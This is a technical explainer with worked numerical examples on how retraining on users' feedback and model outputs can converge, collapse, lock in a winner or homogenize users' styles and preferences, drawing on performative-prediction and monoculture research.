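The proof follows two models through one round of retraining. If they start a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most *B*ε*d*. The new models that best fit these data are then at most (*B*ε/γ)*d* = ρ*d* apart. If one of the two models is the stable point, which retraining does not move, the other's distance from it shrinks each round to at most ρ times what it was.

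In the earlier traffic example, raising the forecast by one minute shortens the delay by half a minute, so ε = 0.5. For squared error, *B*/γ = 1, so ρ = 0.5. Each forecast therefore misses the stable value of 20 minutes by half as much as the one before. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, so that the delay was 50 − 1.5*f* minutes, 20 would still be stable. But an app that started at 19 would then forecast 21.5, 17.75 and 23.4, moving further from 20 each time.

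Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is broken. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which has no curvature, where the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to it. Their convergence guarantee doesn't cover chatbots, because a neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still converge with a non-convex loss, under a slightly different condition on the distribution map. No published study appears to have measured ε for a deployed chatbot, so it is unknown whether any such condition holds.

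Much less is known about ρ above 1. Stable points can still exist if the data change continuously with the model, but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that finding one is *PPAD-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the parameters can grow without limit, a stable point may not exist. In an example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), the stable point disappears at ρ = 1.

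Even weak feedback affects where retraining ends up. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the forecast. In one version, the coin would land heads 60% of the time without feedback, and the feedback strength is 0.2. Retraining then settles on a forecast of 62.5%, which is correct once people have reacted to it. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 66.7%, which overstates the resulting chance of 63.3%. A developer who steers would still choose it because it makes the coin more predictable.

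In that case the stable forecast is nearly as good as the best one, but this doesn't always hold. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable point is the model with the highest performative risk, and retraining converges to it when ρ is between 0.5 and 1.

### A signal the model can't move

Hardt allows the feedback to be strong but assumes that part of the outcome is out of the model's reach. The main example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the most promising ones prominently. Average watch time is then

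α × stable signal + β × current model's prediction.

The *stable signal* is the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the deployed model, such as a video's quality. α is the strength of that signal, and β measures how much a prediction makes itself come true.

If a video's average outcome is *m*, the platform chooses the new prediction *a* that minimises (*a* − *m*)² + δ*a*². The second term is a *regularization* penalty, which discourages large predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives *a* = *m*/(1 + δ), so

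next model = (α × stable signal + β × current model)/(1 + δ).

This rule leaves the model unchanged if the model equals α/(1 + δ − β) times the stable signal. Subtracting this fixed point from both sides shows that each round multiplies the gap between the model and the fixed point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point exactly when β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

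With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, the fixed point is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times the stable signal. The error is multiplied by 0.9 each round, so it falls to a tenth of its original size after about 22 rounds (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). The table tracks two videos that the starting model ranks in the wrong order.

| Round | Prediction for A (quality 0.6) | Prediction for B (quality 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
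| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 22 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

A overtakes B in round 14, even though quality has only a ninth as much weight as the platform's own prediction. The length of a round depends on how often the developer retrains. Twenty-two rounds take five and a half years if the developer retrains every three months, but less than five days on Cursor's five-hour cycle, if users react that fast.

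With β = 1.2 and no penalty, each round multiplies the error by 1.2 and the predictions grow without limit. There is a stable point at 0.1/(1 − 1.2) = −0.5 times the signal, but retraining moves away from it. It also ranks the videos in reverse, because the platform expects good videos to do badly and hides them, which makes them do badly. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, each round multiplies the error by 0.8, and the model converges to 0.1/(1.5 − 1.2) = 1/3 times the signal. The predictions are then lower than the actual watch times, but A again ranks above B.

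Retraining removes the starting model's influence but not the effect of feedback. At β = 0.9, the feedback multiplies the direct effect of quality by ten. The ranking stays the same if β is equal for every video, but Hardt also gives a formula for unequal feedback. Suppose β is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. Without a penalty, A settles at 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 and B at 0.04/0.1 = 0.40. B wins even though A is better and the starting model no longer has any influence. In the same way, a habit-forming style such as flattery could beat one that users would otherwise value more. A penalty above 0.7 would put A back in front, because it limits how far the feedback can compound.

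If only the ranking matters, the developer can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment, a step called *normalization*. The stable signal and the current model can then be pictured as arrows of length 1. Retraining adds α times the signal's arrow to β times the model's arrow, and the developer rescales the result to length 1. Each new arrow points a little more towards the signal. Hardt proved that, for any positive feedback, the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal falls each round to at most β/(α + β) times its previous value, unless the model starts out pointing directly away from the signal. Strong feedback makes this slow. With α = 0.1, reducing the tangent to a tenth takes up to 29 rounds at β = 1.2 and up to about 210 at β = 9.

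A developer may not have to wait. Subtracting one update from the next removes the stable signal and leaves

next change = β/(1 + δ) × previous change.

In the first example, the prediction for A goes from 0.20 to 0.24 and then to 0.276. The changes are 0.04 and 0.036, so β = 0.036/0.04 = 0.9. The stable part of A's watch time is then 0.24 − 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.06. The same calculation for B gives 0.04. We can therefore tell that A is better after two rounds of retraining, 12 rounds before the model ranks A first. With real data, this would work only if the changes were large compared with the sampling noise.

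The same update holds for yes-or-no signals such as Meta's hearts if the log-odds of approval, rather than the rate, are a weighted sum of the stable signal and the model's score, so it plausibly describes a reward model. It also holds when some videos or answers become much rarer than others, as long as none disappears. But low-scoring answers may disappear once a developer trains a language model to produce high-scoring ones.

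### Fresh data and model collapse

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. A fraction λ of the training text comes from the current model and the rest is fresh text from people. With unlimited data, the new model reproduces this mixture:

next model = (1 − λ) × fresh data + λ × current model.

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the fresh data by λ. With 10% fresh text, λ is 0.9, so again the gap falls to a tenth in about 22 rounds. The gap still closes eventually if the fresh fraction declines over time, as long as it declines slowly enough. A fraction of 1/*t* in round *t* is enough, but 1/*t*² is not.

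Convergence is much slower if the developer keeps all the old data, as many do. If the developer adds the same amount of data each round, the gap after *t* rounds is roughly proportional to *t* to the power of −*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the added data that is fresh. Shrinking the gap to a tenth takes on the order of 100 rounds if *s* is 50%, and on the order of ten billion if *s* is 10%. Slow convergence is a problem only if the original pool was bad. A developer who started with good human text has little to correct, and keeping that text protects the model.

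With no fresh text, λ = 1 and the formula predicts no change. But real training sets are finite, so rare material gets lost. If a model gives some answer once in 10,000 replies, a sample of 5,000 replies has a 61% chance of not containing it, and a model trained only on that sample may never give it again. Researchers call the cumulative damage *model collapse*. In early experiments reviewed by Wei and colleagues, models trained repeatedly on their own output lost the unusual parts of the data first, then much of the rest.

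The developer can prevent this by mixing in *reference data*, which is training data from outside the loop, at each round. Earlier work proved that the loop is stable when generated data make up less than a third of the training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to larger shares of generated data, provided the best model the developer can train comes close enough to the real data.

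Their main subject is what happens when users choose which outputs go back into training. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train on it. If users choose from a large number of candidates, each output's share changes according to

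next share = current share × e^*r*/(average of e^*r*),

where *r* is the output's reward, a measure of how much users like it. Two outputs that start level, with rewards that differ by only 0.1, have odds of e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 to 1 after one round and 9 to 1 after 22. Preferences never change in this model, yet a slight preference turns into a 90% share.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward keeps rising until only the highest-reward outputs remain. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found that, with many candidates, *t* rounds of this selection have the same result as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/*t*. Each round therefore lets the model move further from the original. Mixing in real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of those data, though its outputs still shift towards what users like.

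### When preferences follow the model

Wei and colleagues let the preferences move too. Their model has one update for the outputs and one for the users:

*p*′(*x*) = (1 − η) × *p*_ref(*x*) + η × *p*(*x*) × *H*(*x*)

*w*′ = (1 − κ) × *w* + κ × φ̄(*p*′)

In the output update, *p*(*x*) is the share of outputs of kind *x*, and *p*_ref(*x*) is the share of *x* in the reference data. Outputs that users have selected make up a fraction η of the training data. The factor *H*(*x*) describes how selection changes the share of *x*. With many candidates, *H*(*x*) is e^(τ*r*) divided by its average, where *r* is how well *x* matches the users' current preferences *w*, and τ is how decisive their choices are. In the preference update, φ̄(*p*′) is the average features of what the new model shows people, and κ is the speed at which preferences move towards them.

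Without reference data (η = 1), any kind of output can take over completely. Once the model shows only *x* and users want only *x*, neither update changes anything. Wei and colleagues proved that an output with a large enough initial advantage in both the model and the preferences will take over completely, which they call *winner lock-in*. The proof requires a very large advantage. If the kinds of output share no features, it covers only an output that already has more than seven eighths of the total.

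A case with only two kinds of answer shows that a smaller lead can be enough. In it, the model starts with half warm and half dry answers, the reference data have the same split, and τ = 5. The two equations then give these long-run shares.

| Reference data in training | Warm answers if users start out slightly preferring warm | Warm answers if users start out slightly preferring dry |
|---|---|---|
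| None | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

In this example, the two starting points lead to the same result only when reference data make up more than about 71% of the training set. Below that level, reference data limit the winner's share but don't determine which side wins.

Wei and colleagues proved that, with enough reference data, the system always has a single equilibrium and approaches it from any starting point. Their condition is extremely strict because it has to cover the worst case. At τ = 5, user-selected data must make up less than one part in ten billion of the mixture. The evidence for realistic mixtures comes from their experiments.

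### The image and text experiments

The main experiment used an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round the generator produced 10,000 images. A formula standing in for the users selected 5,000 of these images, and the researchers trained the generator further on the selection. They ran similar tests with a second image generator, DDPM, and with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which wrote news items in four categories.

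| Generator | Simulated users start out wanting | Share of that class without reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Main image generator | Airplanes | About 10% at first, over 95% by round 20 |
| DDPM | Airplanes | 58–59% by round 10, in three runs |
| GPT-2 | Sports news | Over 90% by round 10 |

When the simulated users preferred cats instead, cats came to dominate the output. When reference data made up half of the training set, the main generator's airplane share levelled off at around 50%. At 90%, the classes stayed close to equal whichever one users preferred. This is partly because the reference images were evenly divided among the ten classes, so airplanes couldn't have exceeded 19% of the training data even if users had chosen nothing else.

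These experiments are better evidence about selection than about changing preferences. The simulated users wanted only one class from the start, and in the main runs their preferences moved 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, over 80% of the weight was still on the original preference. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between mixtures to the amount of reference data, not to changes in preferences.

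Raising the speed to 30% made airplanes take over more slowly. The model's output was still varied in the early rounds, so users who followed it closely became less fixated on airplanes and chose them less often. Preferences that follow a model can therefore delay lock-in, but they strengthen it once the output has become one-sided.

Wei and colleagues also looked for the cheapest reference data that would keep selected classes from disappearing. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of images, and assumed that pictures of these four classes were expensive to collect.

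| Reference data | Share of training set | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four protected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal mix of all ten classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix met the target with much less data than the larger equal mix because it consisted almost entirely of the four protected classes, with a few automobiles and no birds, cats, deer or dogs. The developer decides which classes this kind of reference data protects. The method worked less well for text, where the researchers aimed for 15% world news and got 14%, even after adjusting the target for GPT-2's known shortfall.

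### Where the two results part ways

In Hardt's model, a fixed part of every outcome comes from the stable signal, and over repeated rounds this contribution eventually outweighs any starting error. In Wei and colleagues' setup, users' original preferences instead lose a fraction κ of their weight in each round, and what replaces them comes from the retrained model.

If α = 0 and β = 1 in Hardt's update, with no penalty, the next model equals the current one. Every starting point is therefore stable, and retraining never corrects an accidental early advantage. With α = 0.1 and β still 1, the predictions grow without limit, but they grow in proportion to the stable signal, so the ranking eventually becomes correct.

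The papers also differ in how the model learns. Hardt's model reproduces an average response, while those of Wei et al. and Ferbach et al. train on what users pick, which favours the winning options even when preferences are fixed. The table shows what happens without reference data or a penalty. Its top left case assumes that β is below 1.

| | Preferences have a fixed part | Preferences only follow the model |
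|---|---|---|
| Model fits average responses | The starting model's influence fades | The starting model's influence lasts |
| Model trains on users' picks | The best-liked output takes over | An output with a sufficient early lead takes over |

Chatbot training lies somewhere between these cases. Reinforcement learning on user ratings favours highly rated responses, but developers also include signals from outside the feedback loop, which can act as reference data. Examples are Meta's annotator-based rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the primary reward signal that OpenAI believed its GPT-4o update had weakened. But such signals anchor the model to the judgment of annotators and developers, which may differ from what users would want if no model had influenced them.

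### When the outside world changes too

Preferences and data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as news, seasons and new laws. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, divide the data in each round into a share *a* that comes from outside causes and a share 1 − *a* that responds to the model. The condition for retraining to close in on the current stable point becomes

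(1 − *a*) × ε*B*/γ < 1.

If half of the data come from outside the model's influence, the other half can respond to the model twice as strongly before retraining becomes unstable. But outside changes also move the stable point, so a model trained on the last round's data always lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic proved a limit on the resulting extra loss, and this limit grows with the total distance the stable point moves.

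In a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people, some applicants adjusted their finances to get a better score. Giving the outside component more weight made retraining perform better when that component stayed the same throughout, but worse when it changed every round.

Outside changes can also mislead a developer who tries to measure feedback from two successive updates. In the video example, suppose A's quality rises from 0.6 to 0.7 between the two rounds, perhaps because its subject is in the news. The second prediction is 0.286 instead of 0.276, and the ratio of the changes is 1.15. The developer would conclude that feedback makes each change larger than the last, although β is still 0.9. Hardt notes that the method needs further assumptions when conditions change. The starting model's influence still fades with retraining if the feedback is weak enough or the penalty large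 enough, but the model may never settle on a single point.

### What would be stable about a preference?

Some tasks have a stable signal that is easy to name. A program that doesn't run fails whichever model wrote it, and a wrong train time makes someone miss a train. The stable signal is harder to name for matters of taste and opinion. It might be what people would want if they had never used an assistant, or what they would want after careful thought. These can differ, and a thumbs-up doesn't directly measure either. New users provide useful evidence because they haven't been influenced by using the assistant, though they may have picked up its style from colleagues or text online.

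A preference can also look stable because it changes slowly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the standard theory has no memory, so it misses such slow changes. If tastes move 1% of the way towards the model in each round, someone comparing two successive updates will see almost no movement and count almost all of the current taste as stable signal. After 100 rounds, however, the original taste has only 37% of its weight left.

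Other influences on people's tastes may wash out the model's influence too slowly to matter. Suppose the model always matches current tastes, and in each round of retraining, family, work and other experiences pull those tastes 1% of the way back to where they would be without the model. The model's influence would take about 230 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size, which is nearly 60 years at four rounds a year.

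When feedback is pooled, the stable signal is a population average. In the earlier example of blunt and careful answers, retraining that removed all of the model's own influence would still arrive at the pooled score difference of 0.10, which does not match any individual user's score difference.

The average also gives more weight to people whom the model influences less. For example, a pool might contain two equally large groups, one wanting a warmth of +1 and the other −1. The first group has α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, while the second is easier to influence, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. Under Hardt's update, the pooled stable part is (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.1 and the average β is 0.8. The model therefore settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, halfway between the average taste of 0 and the taste of the group that is harder to influence.

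Wei and colleagues also represent the whole population with a single set of preferences. They sketch a version with several groups, where each group's choices change the model the others use, but leave open whether the groups' preferences would converge or stay different.

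## When does a shared model make its users more alike?

*Homogenization* means that people, or the things they produce, become more alike. What people produce can become more alike even if their tastes stay different. For example, a thousand people might send the same AI-written birthday message because none of them cares enough to change it.

Two mathematical models describe how a shared assistant could make its users more alike. In one, writers gradually take on part of a language model's style. In the other, people accept an answer that is close to what they wanted because explaining the rest would take too much effort. Both follow earlier work on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

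### Shared hiring algorithms

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but firms that use it get the same ranking, including the same mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list.

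Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly natural conditions, each firm can be better off using the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better on average if they each used their own evaluators. The firm that hires second would benefit from an independent evaluation of the candidates, which the shared ranking doesn't provide.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later showed that the damage is limited. When each firm chooses its ranking method selfishly, the total value of the people hired is still at least half the best achievable total, however many firms there are. The proof assumes that every method is more likely to rank two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. In this research the firms' decisions become correlated, but nobody's taste changes.

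### Two authors and one model

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) applies the idea to writing. It represents an author's style as a probability distribution over linguistic features, such as word choices and sentence structures. To illustrate the model with a single feature, suppose we track only the share of cases in which a writer uses a contraction such as "don't" where "do not" would also fit.

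Each author *i* has a preferred style *r*ᵢ, which never changes, and an actual style *p*ᵢ. The language model has a style *q*. After each round of writing with its help, the author's style becomes

new *p*ᵢ = (1 − α) × current *p*ᵢ + α × [(1 − λ)*r*ᵢ + λ*q*].

The number α sets how fast the author adapts. The conformity weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model's style pulls on the author compared with the author's own preference. The style stops changing when the new *p*ᵢ equals the current one. Subtracting (1 − α)*p*ᵢ from both sides and dividing by α then gives

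*p*ᵢ = (1 − λ)*r*ᵢ + λ*q*.

Thejaswi and colleagues compare three set-ups: a shared model with a fixed style, a shared model that the developer retrains on its users' text, and a separate model for each user. In the retrained case, *q* stops changing when it equals the average style of the training text. If everyone has the same λ, that average is (1 − λ) times the average preferred style plus λ*q*, so *q* must equal the average preferred style, regardless of the model's original style.

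Suppose one author prefers contractions in 80% of cases and the other in 20%, and λ = 0.5. The table shows where their styles settle.

| Set-up | Model's style | First author | Second author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fixed shared model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Shared model retrained equally on both authors | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Shared model retrained with 90% of text from the first author | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
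| Personal models, half of feedback from the pool | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Personal models, no feedback from the pool | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

All three shared models halve the gap between the two authors. When we subtract one author's equation from the other's, λ*q* cancels, leaving (1 − λ)(*r*₁ − *r*₂), so the gap depends only on λ and the authors' preferences. In this model, sharing and conformity narrow the gap, and pooled retraining determines where the common norm lies.

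The location of the norm still matters to the authors. The fixed model moves the second author from 0.20 to 0.55, while a model retrained equally on both authors moves the second only to 0.35. The spread of styles is the same in both cases, so measuring only the spread would miss this difference.

### When some people conform more than others

The gap stays the same only if both authors have the same λ. Suppose the first author conforms little (λ = 0.2) and the second conforms a lot (λ = 0.8). A fixed model at 0.9 gives styles of 0.82 and 0.76, a gap of 0.06, because the second author moves most of the way to a norm near the first author's own style. A fixed model at 0.1 gives 0.66 and 0.12, a gap of 0.54. Retraining equally on both authors' text gives a model at 0.68 and styles of about 0.78 and 0.58, a gap of 0.19. Retraining can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on the position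 of the fixed model it is compared with. As in Hardt's model of retraining, the norm also ends up closer to the author whom the model influences less.

Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors with ten features and widely varying values of λ. Diversity was lowest with the retrained shared model, higher with the fixed shared model and highest with personal models. They caution that the order of the two shared models depends on the starting conditions. Both diversity measures they tried gave the same order, though the sizes of the differences varied. Their main measure, the average *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between authors, can give different values for the same gap at different points on the scale.

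### The personalized case

In the third set-up, a fraction ρ of the feedback to each author's personal model comes from that author, and the rest comes from the pool. If all authors have the same λ, the final gap between their styles is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the gap between their preferred styles. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the final gap is two thirds of 0.60, or 0.40. At ρ = 0, all the personal models become identical. At ρ = 1, each author settles at exactly their preferred style, because their personal model has learned it.

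In the simulations, raising ρ from 0 to 1 increased final diversity from about 0.057 to 0.171, close to the initial 0.175. Diversity first fell below its final level and then partly recovered, because every personal model started as a copy of the same base model and needed time to learn its user's style.

Personalization in practice may preserve less diversity. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) found only indirect evidence that personalization counteracts uniformity. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that when AI agents chose for people, the choices became less diverse, and the size of the reduction depended on what the agents knew about each person.

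### The price of monoculture

So far λ has been a fixed trait. Thejaswi and colleagues also let authors choose λ when the shared model's style is fixed. Authors gain from writing close to the model's norm (weight *b*), since readers and reviewers may find such text clearer. They also gain from standing out from other authors (weight *v*), but lose from moving away from their own preferred style (weight *c*).

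In the simplest version, everyone has the same weights, and each author departs from the norm in a different direction, say one through contractions and another through long sentences. If an author keeps a share *s* = 1 − λ of their own style, the part of the payoff they control is proportional to

(*v* − *b*)*s*² − *c*(1 − *s*)².

When *b* is larger than *v*, this is highest at *s* = *c*/(*b* + *c* − *v*). One author's distinctive style also helps the others stand out, but the author has no reason to count that benefit. Maximising the total payoff means counting it, which replaces *v* with 2*v*, so the best share for the group is *c*/(*b* + *c* − 2*v*) if *b* is larger than 2*v*, and 1 otherwise.

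When *b* = 3 and *c* = *v* = 1, authors keep a third of their own style, but the group would be better off if everyone kept half. The *price of monoculture* is the diversity at the group's optimum divided by the diversity that results from individual choices. Diversity here is an average squared distance, so the price is (1/2)²/(1/3)² = 2.25.

The uncounted benefit is an *externality*, an effect of one person's choice on others that the person doesn't take into account. In a large population, one author's conformity has a tiny effect on each of the others, but the total effect doesn't shrink as the population grows because more authors are affected. Refusing to conform offers no protection, because a writer who values being different has less to stand out from when everyone else sounds alike.

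The price of monoculture can be arbitrarily large. When *b* = 2 and *v* = 1, the group would do best if nobody conformed. With *c* = 1, authors keep half of their style and the price is 4. With *c* = 0.1, they keep one eleventh and the price is 121. But the price compares amounts of diversity, not welfare. In the units of the payoff formula, the average welfare loss is 0.25 in the first case and only 0.08 in the second. Authors in the second case hardly mind changing their style, and for the group the gain in clarity cancels the loss of distinctiveness. The factor of two in the hiring model limits a loss of welfare, so it can't be compared with a price of 121.

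The externality can also be positive if two authors differ from the norm in the same direction. Both authors in the earlier example prefer fewer contractions than the fixed model, which is at 0.90. If the first author conformed fully, they would move from 0.85 to 0.90, further from the second author's 0.55, and both would stand out more. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that this can't happen when authors differ from the norm in unrelated or opposing directions.

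### Accepting a good enough answer

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023, revised 2026) starts from the effort it takes to tell an AI what you want. Each user has a preference on a single scale, such as how formal an email should be, and preferences follow a bell curve. The AI has learned this distribution but has no information about where a particular user falls on it.

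A user can say nothing and take the default answer, which matches the average preference. They can explain what they want, which takes more effort the more precise they are. Or they can do the task without the AI and get exactly what they want, at a fixed cost Γ. If they explain, they get

output = (1 − *w*) × what the user conveyed + *w* × default,

where a more precise explanation means a smaller *w*. Measured in standard deviations from the average, a user at distance *d* has an expected loss of

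*w*(1 − *w*) + *w*²*d*² − (*k*/2) ln *w*.

The first term comes from the imprecision of the explanation and the second from the pull of the default. Together they give the expected squared difference between the output and the user's preference. The last term is a penalty for the effort of explaining, and *k* sets how heavily that effort counts. The penalty is zero if the user says nothing (*w* = 1) and grows without limit as *w* approaches 0, so nobody explains perfectly. With *k* = 1 and Γ = 1.1, the best choices for users are as follows.

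| Distance from average | Best choice | Mismatch | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | Accept the default | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | Explain | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | Explain | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2 | Work without the AI | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

About 61% of users are within a distance of √0.75 ≈ 0.87 and accept the default. Another 33% explain, and the 6% beyond a distance of about 1.89 work alone.

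The most unusual users have the largest total loss, but the work of moderately unusual users changes the most. For them, explaining what they want is not quite worth the effort, so they accept the default, and a developer may hear little from them. People closer to the average lose little by accepting the default, while more unusual people make the effort to correct it or leave.

Castro and colleagues proved that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, and that the variation shrinks further as explaining those preferences takes more effort. If people can stop using the AI, outputs regain some of their variation when explaining takes a great deal of effort, because the most unusual users go back to working alone.

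The default also lets its developer move a population without making it noticeably less satisfied. Suppose everyone accepts the default and the developer shifts it by 0.1. All outputs move by 0.1, but almost half of users are closer to the default than before. Gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average squared mismatch rises only from 1 to 1.01. In general, the average output can't shift by more than the default does. The average shift stays small if explaining or working alone takes little effort, and it approaches the full amount if both take a great deal of effort.

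### When the outputs become training data

Castro and colleagues then have each new AI learn people's preferences from the previous round's outputs. At this stage, they assume that everyone uses the AI. With *k* = 1, 61% of users already have the same default answer in the first round's training data. The next AI gives less weight to unusual requests because they are rarer in its data.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the data stay normally distributed and a user's explanation has a noise variance of 1. If the training data also have a variance of 1, the output moves halfway from the default to what the user conveyed. If the training data's variance has fallen to 0.25, the same explanation moves the output only a fifth of the way (0.25/1.25). Users now need more effort to get the same result, and some stop trying. Their outputs make the next training set even less varied, which Castro and colleagues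 call a homogenization "death spiral". The cause is that users rationally limit their effort, so the spiral can happen even with an AI that learns its data perfectly. Unlike model collapse, it doesn't depend on rare material dropping out of finite samples.

In the simulations, outputs moved towards the default, but users who explained themselves also created smaller clusters on either side of it. These clusters attracted other outputs in later rounds, so a population could end up with a few standard answers instead of one.

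Whether all variety disappears depends on the most unusual users.

| Distribution of preferences | Long-run result if everyone uses the AI |
|---|---|
| Bounded: nobody is further than *B* from the average | All outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds |
| Unbounded with finite variance, such as a bell curve | Some variety remains after any finite number of rounds, but it may shrink towards zero |
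| Very heavy tails, with infinite variance | The variance of outputs stays infinite |

In the bounded case, explaining can reduce a user's mismatch by at most *B*², the mismatch at the far edge. As the training data narrow, the effort needed for an explanation precise enough to change the output eventually exceeds *B*², and even the most unusual user gives up explaining. Without a bound, there are always some users far enough out that explaining is worth the effort.

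The heavy-tailed result offers limited reassurance, because a tiny number of extreme outputs can keep the variance infinite while most people receive the default. The bounded case may be closer to practice, since any real population has a most extreme member. The theorem for that case gives no estimate of how many rounds the collapse would take.

### What can stop the spiral

If people can work without the AI with a finite amount of effort, variety never disappears completely. At Γ = 1.1, everyone more than √1.1 ≈ 1.05 from the average, or about 29% of people, would rather work alone than accept the default. Castro and colleagues found that diversity can then rise and fall in cycles. As the AI's output narrows, unusual users leave, and their own work adds variety to the next training set. This makes the AI useful to them again, so they return and the narrowing restarts. The cycle depends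 on people still being able to do the work themselves. In one simulation, where working alone took extreme effort for the most unusual people, they never left, and diversity stayed at the cycle's lowest level.

This rescue also works only if the developer trains on work by people who don't use its product. That may happen if the training data come from public text, but people who leave an assistant stop supplying ratings and conversations. In Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete model, departures from a group made the service worse for that group. Leaving can therefore help or harm the next model, depending on where the developer gets its data.

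Making it easier for users to explain their preferences also helps, if it happens soon enough. Castro and colleagues proved that the effort required can fall fast enough for the original diversity to return in full, even if explaining always takes some effort. With bounded preferences, the effort can also fall so slowly that all outputs become identical first. Easier communication then makes no difference, because the AI gives weight only to the default.

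A developer can also preserve variety by adding data from people outside the loop, but the effect depends heavily on who those people are. In a simulation where preferences had a variance of 1, adding the most unusual 1% of the population to each training set kept the variance of outputs at 0.57. Adding the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05, because those people mostly wanted what the AI already produced. Filtering out odd ratings or texts as noise may therefore remove the data that do the most to preserve variety.

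### Letting the assistant ask

In these calculations, the user has to decide what to explain. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study an assistant that can ask instead. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences. Users come in two types with opposite typical answers, and each user departs from their type on any one preference with probability *p*. The assistant asks some questions and guesses the remaining answers from what it has learned about the population. The user loses one point for each question and one for each wrong guess.

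Suppose there are ten preferences, *p* = 0.1, and 80% of users belong to the majority type. If the assistant asks nothing, its best policy is to give everyone the majority's typical answers.

| Questions asked | Majority's average score | Minority's average score | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

If the assistant asks each user one question, the minority is no longer at a disadvantage, and the assistant produces two kinds of output instead of one. Users in the majority are worse off, because they have to answer a question they didn't need and because an untypical answer sometimes leads the assistant to mistake their type. Average satisfaction hardly changes, so a developer that looks only at that average would have no reason to have the assistant ask.

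### How far the assumptions hold

Both main models keep people's underlying preferences fixed, so they leave out any effect a shared model might have on what people want. To see what could happen, suppose that in the first model each author's preferred style also moves 1% of the way towards their actual style in every round, with λ = 0.5 and actual styles adjusting quickly. Unlike in the original model, the gap between the two authors then eventually vanishes, halving about every 138 rounds. As before, retraining affects only where the authors end up, which is 0.9 with a fixed model and 0.5 with a model retrained equally on both.

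The strength of the pull is unknown. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the values of λ in their simulations for illustration and didn't estimate them from real writers. They also left out colleagues, books and other influences, which might keep styles apart or spread a model's style to people who never use it.

The spiral rests on strong assumptions about the AI, including that once its training data contain only one answer, no instruction can produce another. Real chatbots learn from large amounts of older human text and can usually write an informal email on request even if their default is formal, so explaining what you want is unlikely to become useless. A narrower default could still have a large effect if many people accept it without asking for something else. In the experiments in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues,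 2026), diversity fell most steeply in the condition that represented users copying the AI's answer unchanged.

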